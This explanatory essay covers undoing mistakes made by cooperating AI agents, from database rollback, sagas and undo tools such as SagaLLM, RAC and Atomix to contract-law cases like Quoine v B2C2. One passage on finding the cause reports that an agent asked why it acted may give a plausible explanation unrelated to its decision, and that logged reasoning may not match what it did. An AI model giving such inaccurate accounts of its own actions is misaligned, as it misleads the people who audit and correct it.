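Suppose the wholesaler's booking and its reorder are separate transactions. The booking lowers the recorded stock from 500 cartons to 212. The reorder reads 212 and requests a pallet. Then the booking fails and the database cancels it. Because the reorder relied on the cancelled figure, the database has to cancel it too, along with anything that relied on the reorder. Engineers call this a *cascading abort*.

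If the reorder has already committed, the database can't cancel it, which makes this an *unrecoverable schedule* (a schedule is the order in which a database runs the steps of several transactions). Databases avoid this by letting a transaction commit only after every transaction whose data it read has committed. A stricter rule lets transactions read only committed data, which also prevents cascading aborts. Under either rule, the reorder has to wait for the booking.

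These rules offer little protection against a misreading, because a mistaken booking for 288 cartons commits normally instead of failing. Someone discovers the error hours later. By then, other transactions have read the wrong figure, which the rules allow because it was committed.

Restoring an old copy of the database can do further harm. If the wholesaler sells 50 cartons to other customers after the wrong booking, its records show 162 cartons in stock. Restoring the morning's copy would reset the count to 500, erasing the sale of those 50 cartons and the café chain's 12. Adding back the 276 cartons booked by mistake gives the correct count, 438.

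Waghmare and Sufi saw the same effect when they tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. If someone else had changed the file in the meantime, restoring a saved copy erased that person's work. A merge kept the later changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later.

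### The domino effect

Rollback is harder when two systems exchange messages and save their states at different times. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this problem in conventional software in 1975.

Suppose a buying agent and a supplier's agent both start at 9:00. The buying agent saves its state, or makes a *checkpoint*, at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40. The supplier's agent does so at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:30. They send each other these messages:

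- 9:05, buyer to supplier
- 9:15, supplier to buyer
- 9:25, buyer to supplier
- 9:35, supplier to buyer
- 9:42, buyer to supplier

At 9:45, the buying agent finds an error and returns to its 9:40 checkpoint. That cancels its 9:42 message, which the supplier's agent has already received, so the supplier's agent returns to 9:30. This cancels the supplier's agent's 9:35 message. The buying agent's 9:40 checkpoint includes that message, so the buying agent must go back to 9:20, which cancels its 9:25 message and sends the supplier's agent back to 9:10. Two more steps return both agents to 9:00, so they lose 45 minutes of work because of an error that was at most five minutes old.

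Randell called this the *domino effect*. If both agents had saved their states together at 9:40, with no message in transit, both could have returned to 9:40 without rolling back any further. Knight's engineers ran into a related problem when they rolled back the router's code but not the systems that sent it orders.

An AI agent also has to keep its memory consistent with the systems it has changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what the agent did outside it. An agent whose memory is reset to 9:00 may therefore forget that it ordered a pallet at 9:02 and order another. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the agent's memory and its working environment, and lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt when it resumes. This works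 for an environment under the tool's control, but a manufacturer's order book is outside that control.

### Actions that have left the system

A company can't roll back a bank transfer after sending it. Suppose a payment agent's last checkpoint was at 9:20 and it pays a supplier at 9:30. If a fault at 9:35 returns the agent to 9:20, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. To be safe, it has to hold the payment for ten minutes, until the next checkpoint, at 9:40, has recorded the decision to pay. Engineers call this the *output commit problem*.

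A payment held in this way is released once the system can show that it will never need to return to a point before the decision. A misread order can easily pass that test, because the system may have accurately recorded the wrong decision. A ten-minute hold, by contrast, gives a person time to object.

### Sagas

Some business processes last for days, and a company can't keep everything on hold until the last step succeeds. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, the *saga*. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones that commit separately, each paired with an action that can offset it (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026).

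The wholesaler's saga might have four steps: reserve the cartons (T₁), order a pallet (T₂), charge the café chain (T₃) and send the van (T₄). If the van can't leave, the software works backwards. It refunds the charge (C₃), cancels the pallet (C₂) and releases the cartons (C₁). The full sequence is:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

This ends in an acceptable state but not the original one. The manufacturer may keep a cancellation fee, and the café chain's bank statement shows a charge and a refund. Other agents could also see the intermediate steps. If another café asked for oat milk while the 288 cartons were reserved, it may have heard that none was left and bought elsewhere, and releasing the cartons doesn't recover that sale.

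### Repairs that start a second cascade

A compensating action is also a signal, so another agent can misread it. The simplest failure is to repeat the original error. Suppose the wholesaler cancels the 288 cartons and the café chain's agent sends a new order for "oat milk, 12". If nobody has found out why the first order went wrong, the order agent reads 12 as cases again.

An agent that had no part in the original misunderstanding can misread the repair. The wholesaler's forecasting program recorded the false order as a jump in demand. When 276 cartons come back, it may record a collapse in demand, and the stock agent may then cancel next week's regular pallet. The shelves would then run empty, because customers are still buying the same amount as before. If the return carried the original order's number, the program could remove both entries instead of treating them as separate changes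 in demand.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. Recipients that acted on the notification need that message, but it may confuse any that never received the notification, and an AI agent in that position might respond by cancelling something else.

Two repairs can also conflict. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, the wholesaler might cut the order to 12 cartons while the café chain, having found the same mistake, buys 12 from a competitor. Each repair is sensible on its own, but together they leave the chain with 24 cartons.

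A lost reply can cause a duplicate payment or refund. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on AI agents doing business tasks such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money. It ran the tasks in pairs under matched conditions. In one run everything worked, and in the other the server carried out an action but its confirmation never reached the agent. The main study covered 2,880 pairs across 12 tasks, with two small language models.

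The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. On tasks they had completed normally, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7 per cent of the time. With simple retries, 53.3 per cent of trials produced a duplicate action, such as a second charge. The retries followed a fixed rule in the software, so the duplicates show what happens when a program treats a missing confirmation as a failure. They are weaker evidence of how well a model would judge what a missing confirmation means.

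Adding a unique number to each action helped only when the receiving service checked it. Three of the 12 services did, and agents using them always recovered without duplicates. Another three avoided duplicates by other means, and the remaining six had no protection. Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal work and recovery in newer commercial models. They list a fault that occurs during a compensating action as a possibility, but did not test it.

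### Undo systems for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to give AI agents an undo function. It argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would carry it out, so an agent could act first and let a person check afterwards. GoEX can reverse changes to databases and files by keeping earlier versions or by running an opposite command. For online services, a developer supplies an undo for each action or a language model writes one.

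GoEX can test an undo command on a small copy of the database before running it on the real one. The language model creates both the command and the copy, so a misunderstanding could affect both. When an action has no undo, GoEX limits the damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use. Patil and colleagues describe a working design but do not measure how often its undo succeeds.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of AI agents. The system pairs each action with a compensating one, keeps a graph of which actions depend on which, and logs inputs, outputs and the model's stated reasoning. If a flight booking fails, the system can use the graph to find the hotel and train bookings that depended on the flight.

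Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems. In one, friends travelling to a wedding learn at 1 p.m. that an accident has tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, though he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM kept a fixed record of completed steps to prevent this kind of mistake. Chang and Geng compared plans and did not cancel any real bookings. They describe individual cases without giving success rates, so their results don't show how reliably SagaLLM repairs damage.

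RAC, the system that Perera and colleagues built, relies less on a language model. An ordinary program records every action. When one fails, the program retries it, looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for earlier actions in reverse order. A model may still help to find the alternative or the right compensating action. The researchers wrote three problems with faults that the instructions didn't mention and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded:

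| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | Modified SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last problem, the agent had to cancel the first two flights. When the researchers repeated this problem with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, no system, including RAC, succeeded in any run. Three runs per problem are too few for firm conclusions. Perera and colleagues also had to modify SagaLLM because its published code failed, so the comparison may not reflect SagaLLM's original design.

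With its limits removed, the modified SagaLLM kept making new plans and undoing old ones on the second problem. It performed about 34,000 needless compensating actions and used five million tokens before it stopped without solving the problem. A cap on the number of repairs would have stopped this loop.

RAC also treats an action as having no lasting effects if it can't find a way to compensate for it. This is convenient for searches but dangerous for payments. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead puts any action it doesn't recognise in its most severe class.

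*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent make reversible bookings immediately and compensates by cancelling them if the task fails. It holds e-mails and money transfers, which compensation can't fix, until the whole task is ready to commit. It also records what information the agent relied on, and aborts the task if another task has changed that information in the meantime. This could stop a promise based on an outdated stock count, provided the stock update also went through Atomix.

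In 500 trials, an agent tried to send an e-mail that the system should have stopped. Without protection, all 500 went out. With saga-style compensation, 400 still went out, because a sent e-mail cannot be taken back. Returning to checkpoints let 200 through, and Atomix let none through. Two other methods also stopped all 500, but they needed more custom code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 valid e-mails.

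Atomix stood out less on ordinary faults. When the researchers made 30 per cent of tool calls fail in a simulated shop, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for checkpoints and at most two for the other methods.

These results depend on someone labelling each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the e-mails as reversible, 300 of 500 invalid ones were sent. If a task includes two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one at a time, and the second can fail after the first has gone through. Atomix also relies on other software to check what a message means.

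Two related designs, *Cordon* (2026) and *Agentic Transaction* (2026), also treat a whole task as the unit to commit or undo. *Agentic Transaction* lets a task commit only if its result meets specified conditions. A condition such as "no order above twice the customer's usual amount" could stop the order for 288 cartons, but someone has to write that condition.

People may disagree about which actions are reversible in the first place. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. They put 115 of them, about a fifth, in the most severe class, which includes anything deliberately sent to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were more severe. (Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent for irreversible actions is much lower partly because it counts how often agents did something,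 and agents can use the riskiest tools rarely.)

Most research on how agents store and manage information doesn't address undoing mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found some form of rollback in 27. Methods for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

### Finding the cause

Before repairing the damage, a company needs to know which message went wrong and what depended on it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work this out from the records of failed tasks. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, which took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases they marked first.

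The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best result for the exact step was 14.2 per cent. Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would have scored about 21 and 12 per cent, so the models helped somewhat in identifying the agent and very little in identifying the step.

The two scores came from different methods, as reading the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent and reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step. On records from one carefully designed team, using the first method to choose an agent and the second to search that agent's steps raised accuracy in finding the step from 7.9 to 12.3 per cent. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of every basic method fell to nearly zero.

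Most of these tests used GPT-4o, an older model, so current models may do better. In 2025, though, two models built for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. The methods were more useful for spotting patterns across many failures, and all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the designed team. That can help a company decide which agent to improve, but it can't help the wholesaler decide which of this morning's orders to cancel.

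Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. In the oat milk case, the café chain's agent could have written "cartons", or the wholesaler's agent could have asked what it meant. Under this rule, the blame falls on the café chain because its agent's mistake came first.

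Logs often leave out the evidence needed to tell why an order went wrong. The café chain's log shows that its agent sent "12" and received a confirmation of "12", which looks like a success. The wholesaler's log shows that its agent received "12" and booked 288. The agent may have read 12 as cases, or it may have understood cartons but used the wrong product code, which converted the number. The logged messages would be the same either way, but the first error calls for a unit field in every order and the second for a correction to the product list.

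A more useful entry would say that the agent read 12 as 12 cases of 24, that the message gave no unit, and that "case" came from a default setting. Asking the agent afterwards why it booked 288 is a poor substitute, because it may give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision. Running the order again may not help either, since the agent may read it correctly the second time. Even reasoning logged at the time may not match what the agent did, a mismatch that Cemri and colleagues found in their records. It is safer to make the agent fill in the unit before it books anything, and have the booking program use that unit. The log then records the unit that produced the 288 cartons.

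### Preparing for repair

Companies can make repairs easier by putting reversible steps first. The wholesaler could reserve the cartons, draft the pallet order and check the customer's purchase history before it sends or charges anything. Suppose each of these three steps independently has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a misreading. Then about 34 per cent of misreadings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would reach the first irreversible step, compared with all of them if the wholesaler charged the customer first.

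Agents that work together also need consistent checkpoints, which they can make without stopping work. In a method that Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985, the buying agent saves its state and immediately sends the supplier's agent a marker. When the marker arrives, the supplier's agent saves its own state before handling any later message, then sends a marker back. Until that marker arrives, the buying agent also saves any incoming messages, since the supplier's agent sent them before its own checkpoint. If messages arrive in order, neither checkpoint can show a message as received that the other doesn't show as sent, which is the mismatch that set off the domino effect. Two companies would have to agree in advance on the method and on who may call for a rollback.

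Finally, each decision needs a record of the messages it relied on. Patil and colleagues suggest a shared transaction number that lets a system find related actions and possibly reverse them. If the café chain's order is number 41, the wholesaler's booking, the pallet order and the van booking would each list 41 as a source. Someone who discovers the mistake can then search for 41 and find all three without disturbing the day's other orders. *Always-On Agents* stresses that software has to record the links when an agent acts, because it can't rebuild them reliably later. Xie and colleagues found that late corrections have far more accumulated error to undo, so the links become more valuable with time.

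Some decisions rely on thousands of messages at once. The wholesaler's forecast for next month draws on every sale, so a list of its sources would be too long for anyone to check. The company can instead remove order 41 from the data and run the forecast again. If the new forecast calls for fewer pallets, the company has to find out which pallets the manufacturer has already shipped.

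## Can a deal that two agents misunderstood be cancelled?

Suppose the café chain's order for "12" becomes an order for 288 cartons of oat milk, and the chain refuses to pay for the extra 276. Contract law determines whether it can refuse. Courts developed the rules on misunderstanding for deals between people and have since applied them to conventional trading programs, so we must partly infer how they apply to AI agents.

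### Two ships called Peerless

In the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to buy 125 bales of cotton due to arrive in Liverpool from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships of that name were making the journey, one leaving in October and the other in December. The buyer meant the first and the seller meant the second, and neither knew there were two. When the December ship arrived, the buyer refused the cotton, and the court ruled in the buyer's favour. Lawyers usually cite the case for the rule that there is no contract if the parties give an important term different meanings and neither meaning is more reasonable.

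The second condition often decides the outcome, because a court first looks for the meaning that a reasonable person in the parties' position would have understood. If the wholesaler's price list quoted oat milk only by the case, a court might hold the café chain to 12 cases. If the chain had bought a dozen cartons every week for a year, a court might hold the wholesaler to 12 cartons. The order would fail only if the evidence favoured neither reading.

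Cotton prices had dropped sharply by the time the December ship reached Liverpool, so the buyer had good reason to want out of the deal, whichever ship it had meant. A rule that lets companies cancel misunderstood orders also gives them a reason to claim a misunderstanding when prices move against them.

### Contracts that no person reads

Two programs can form a binding contract without anyone reading their messages. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that most states have enacted, explicitly recognises such contracts and treats a program as a tool of the company that uses it. A 2005 United Nations convention also recognises them.

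The Act helps less when the programs misunderstand each other. Its rules on errors, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* reproduces as state law, cover messages that go wrong in transmission between the parties. Under one rule, if two companies have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that company can escape the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree to read back every order above 500 units. A fault turns an order for 100 into one for 1,000, and the supplier's agent skips the read-back. The buyer can refuse the 1,000 because it followed the procedure.

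Another rule lets a person cancel a deal if they made a mistake while dealing with a company's program and the program gave them no chance to correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The rule does not protect a company whose own program makes the mistake.

The parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern all other errors, probably including the oat milk order, because the "12" reached the wholesaler unaltered. The café chain's matching confirmation may not settle the matter. Under the Act, an automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived but does not by itself prove that the content received matches the content sent. It is even weaker evidence that both sides understood the content the same way.

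### A failed price feed in Singapore

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to trades between two programs. As far as the court knew, no court had done this before. Neither program used AI.

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. A quoting program set Quoine's offers using prices from other exchanges.

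On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but overlooked a related change to the quoting program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Nobody received an alert because the alert setting was switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up the remaining orders.

Two customers had borrowed Ether from Quoine. The exchange's software checked such loans by calculating the cost of buying back the Ether at the prices currently on offer. On the night of 19 April, almost no Ether was on offer at a normal price. The software therefore greatly overestimated the customers' debts, treated them as unable to cover their loans, and began buying Ether for them at the best price available.

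The best price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its software normally calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price so that it would keep running if there were too few orders. The fallback was 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, when the Ether was worth about 12 Bitcoin at the market rate. The exchange's software also failed to check whether the customers could pay, and spent about 3,000 Bitcoin on behalf of a customer who had only 13.5.

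At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 e-mailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the Bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the majority upheld the trades

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website warning that the exchange might cancel trades based on an "aberrant value". The majority held that Quoine had not properly notified customers that this was a new term. The warning would not have applied anyway, because it covered prices that the exchange's system had calculated wrongly, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price it was designed to quote.

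Quoine's main defence was that its two customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew about it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known and acted unconscionably. But the majority found that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of the deal rather than about a term.

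The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case their first conclusion was wrong. No person was involved when the programs made the trades, and both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the software until the programs made the trades.

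Boonen passed this test. The trial judge accepted that he added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen also lowered the price twice, the second time from 50 Bitcoin to 10. He knew that it might appear on the exchange but doubted that anyone would trade at it. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades.

B2C2 still did not get the Bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much by the trial that the judge thought handing it over would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The amount of compensation remained to be decided.

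### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about a term in the usual sense, but thought the law should adapt to deals between programs. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. In his view, any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2's e-mail showed that B2C2 had seen it. He considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall after that.

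Mance didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case. The same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable, and a court would still have needed a way to deal with them.

The majority had rejected a similar proposal from Quoine, which had asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The judges called this artificial. The traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review each trade, so the court would not give them that chance afterwards.

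Mance's test is easier to apply to an absurd price than to an ordinary-looking order. A trader can tell that a price of 250 times the market rate is wrong without knowing anything about the other side. An order for 288 cartons looks wrong only to someone who knows this customer normally buys 12, so the café chain might fail even under the more generous test.

### When no programmer chose the answer

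In the Quoine case, the majority could examine Boonen's reasons because he had chosen the number 10 himself. No programmer decided that the wholesaler's AI agent should read "12" as 12 cases, and the agent might read the next order differently. The trial judge expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The majority's test would still be useful in one way, because it considers anything that the people who wrote or run a program learn before the deal. Suppose the wholesaler's staff discover on Monday that their agent is inflating a customer's orders, and let it continue because they like the extra sales. A court could count that knowledge against the wholesaler when the agent misreads Tuesday's order.

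The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since drafted a template for national legislation, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which explicitly covers programs whose output can vary. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a supplement to existing laws on electronic transactions, intended for uses that include AI and deals between machines.

Under the template, companies can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the program to carry it out. A company can't disown an action merely because the result was unexpected. That would make it hard for the wholesaler to argue that the AI agent's booking was not its own.

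Legislatures can adopt an optional UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions. If a company could not reasonably have expected an action by the program it used, the other party can't rely on that action if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it. The companies can agree otherwise.

Suppose the café chain's agent misreads a stock report and orders 2,400 cartons when the chain has never bought more than 24. The chain would have a good case under this rule, because the wholesaler's own records show that the order is extraordinary. The rule helps less with the original "12", because the chain's agent sent the message the chain expected, and the surprising action was the wholesaler's booking.

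It is also unclear how the optional rule would have affected the Quoine case, because the rule does not specify when the other party must have known. If only the moment of the trade counts, B2C2 could argue that nobody there knew anything that night. If a party can't rely on a trade after learning that it was an accident, B2C2's e-mail would count heavily against it. The majority and Mance disagreed on a similar point.

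A template binds no one until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a model law for Commonwealth countries is meant to make this template and UNCITRAL's other recent ones easier to adopt. UNCITRAL (2026) included the template in a June note taking stock of its texts on electronic commerce.

### How stock exchanges cancel trades

Stock exchanges avoid most of these arguments because their rulebooks let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. They decide which trades qualify mainly by comparing the price with a reference price, such as the last price before the trouble began, so nobody has to establish what a programmer knew. Members also accept the rulebook in advance, whereas Quoine tried to rely on a warning that never became part of its terms.

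After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges cancelled the trades whose prices were furthest from those just before the steepest fall, including trades at one cent and at $100,000. They chose the cut-off afterwards, so no one trading during the crash could know which trades would be cancelled. Regulators later approved rules that set cut-offs in advance.

When Knight's router sent unwanted orders in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades only in the few stocks, out of 154, whose prices had moved furthest. Knight had to honor the rest, even though they were plainly accidental. A rule that cancels trades based on price protects the market from extreme prices, but it doesn't help a company that makes millions of unwanted trades at fairly normal prices.

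### Cancelling a deal that others have relied on

Cancelling one trade can harm someone who has already made another that depends on it. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $10 in a crash. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $10 and sells them at $30 as the price recovers, for a profit of $20,000. The exchange then cancels every trade made at less than half the original price. This cancels the trader's purchase but not the sale, so the trader has to buy 1,000 shares at the restored price of $40 to deliver them, and loses $10,000. Traders who fear this may refuse to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

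In the Quoine case, B2C2's software resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent a reversal, but Mance had such situations in mind when he proposed making the trades voidable. A court could then set them aside, or refuse to do so if that would harm an innocent buyer.

Harm to others is a particular problem in a cascade because usually only the first deal contains a misunderstanding. Even if the café chain can cancel its order for 288 cartons, the wholesaler has still ordered another pallet from the manufacturer. That order was clear, and the manufacturer had no reason to doubt it. The majority in the Quoine case considered a similar situation, in which someone accepts a third party's offer because of a falsehood told by another party. The contract stands if the third party didn't know about the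 falsehood and had no part in it. The wholesaler would therefore probably have to pay for the pallet or negotiate a cancellation.

### Getting the money back

If the café chain's agent has already paid, the chain may win the legal argument and have a claim to a refund but still not get its money back. Card payments usually come with a procedure for disputing a charge. A bank transfer through an instant payment system is normally final once it arrives, so the sender has to ask the recipient to return it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leaves electronic fund transfers to other laws because the systems that carry them involve many parties besides the buyer and the seller.

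Quoine could reverse its trades quickly because customers' balances were entries in its own database. It had no such control over Bitcoin that B2C2 had sold on other exchanges.

New payment schemes for AI agents are designed to make disputes easier to settle by recording what the customer authorised. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, the customer approves a digitally signed mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. The mandate could show that an agent had spent too much or bought the wrong product. It would not settle what an order for "12" meant unless it included the unit, and the chance of a refund would still depend on the payment method and the seller's terms.

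### Who should bear the cost

Companies have a reason to be careful if they are held to their agents' deals. Quoine could have prevented the disputed trades by updating the quoting program, leaving the alert on, checking that customers could pay, or writing a proper cancellation rule into its terms. If it could cancel the trades afterwards without losing money, it would have less reason to take these precautions. The other side also needs to know when a deal is safe to act on, especially if its own agents will place further orders within seconds.

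But the person bound by a deal is not always the one who was careless. Quoine's two customers had not caused the fault, and the exchange's software traded on their behalf without contacting them first. If the trades had stood, the customers would have owed thousands of Bitcoin, and Quoine's terms disclaimed liability for customers' losses. Quoine was sued only because it had cancelled the trades itself.

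If a strict rule lets a company keep whatever another firm's faulty agent gives it, the company also has little reason to report the fault. B2C2 reported the fault within hours, but another firm might say nothing and let its program keep trading.

Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle much of this in advance. The café chain and the wholesaler could agree that either may cancel, within an hour, any order for more than three times the usual quantity, if it pays any costs the other has already incurred. The order for 288 cartons, 24 times the usual quantity, would qualify. The wholesaler's stock agent would also have to wait until the hour was up before ordering from the manufacturer, because otherwise the chain could cancel on time and still owe the wholesaler for a pallet of oat milk.
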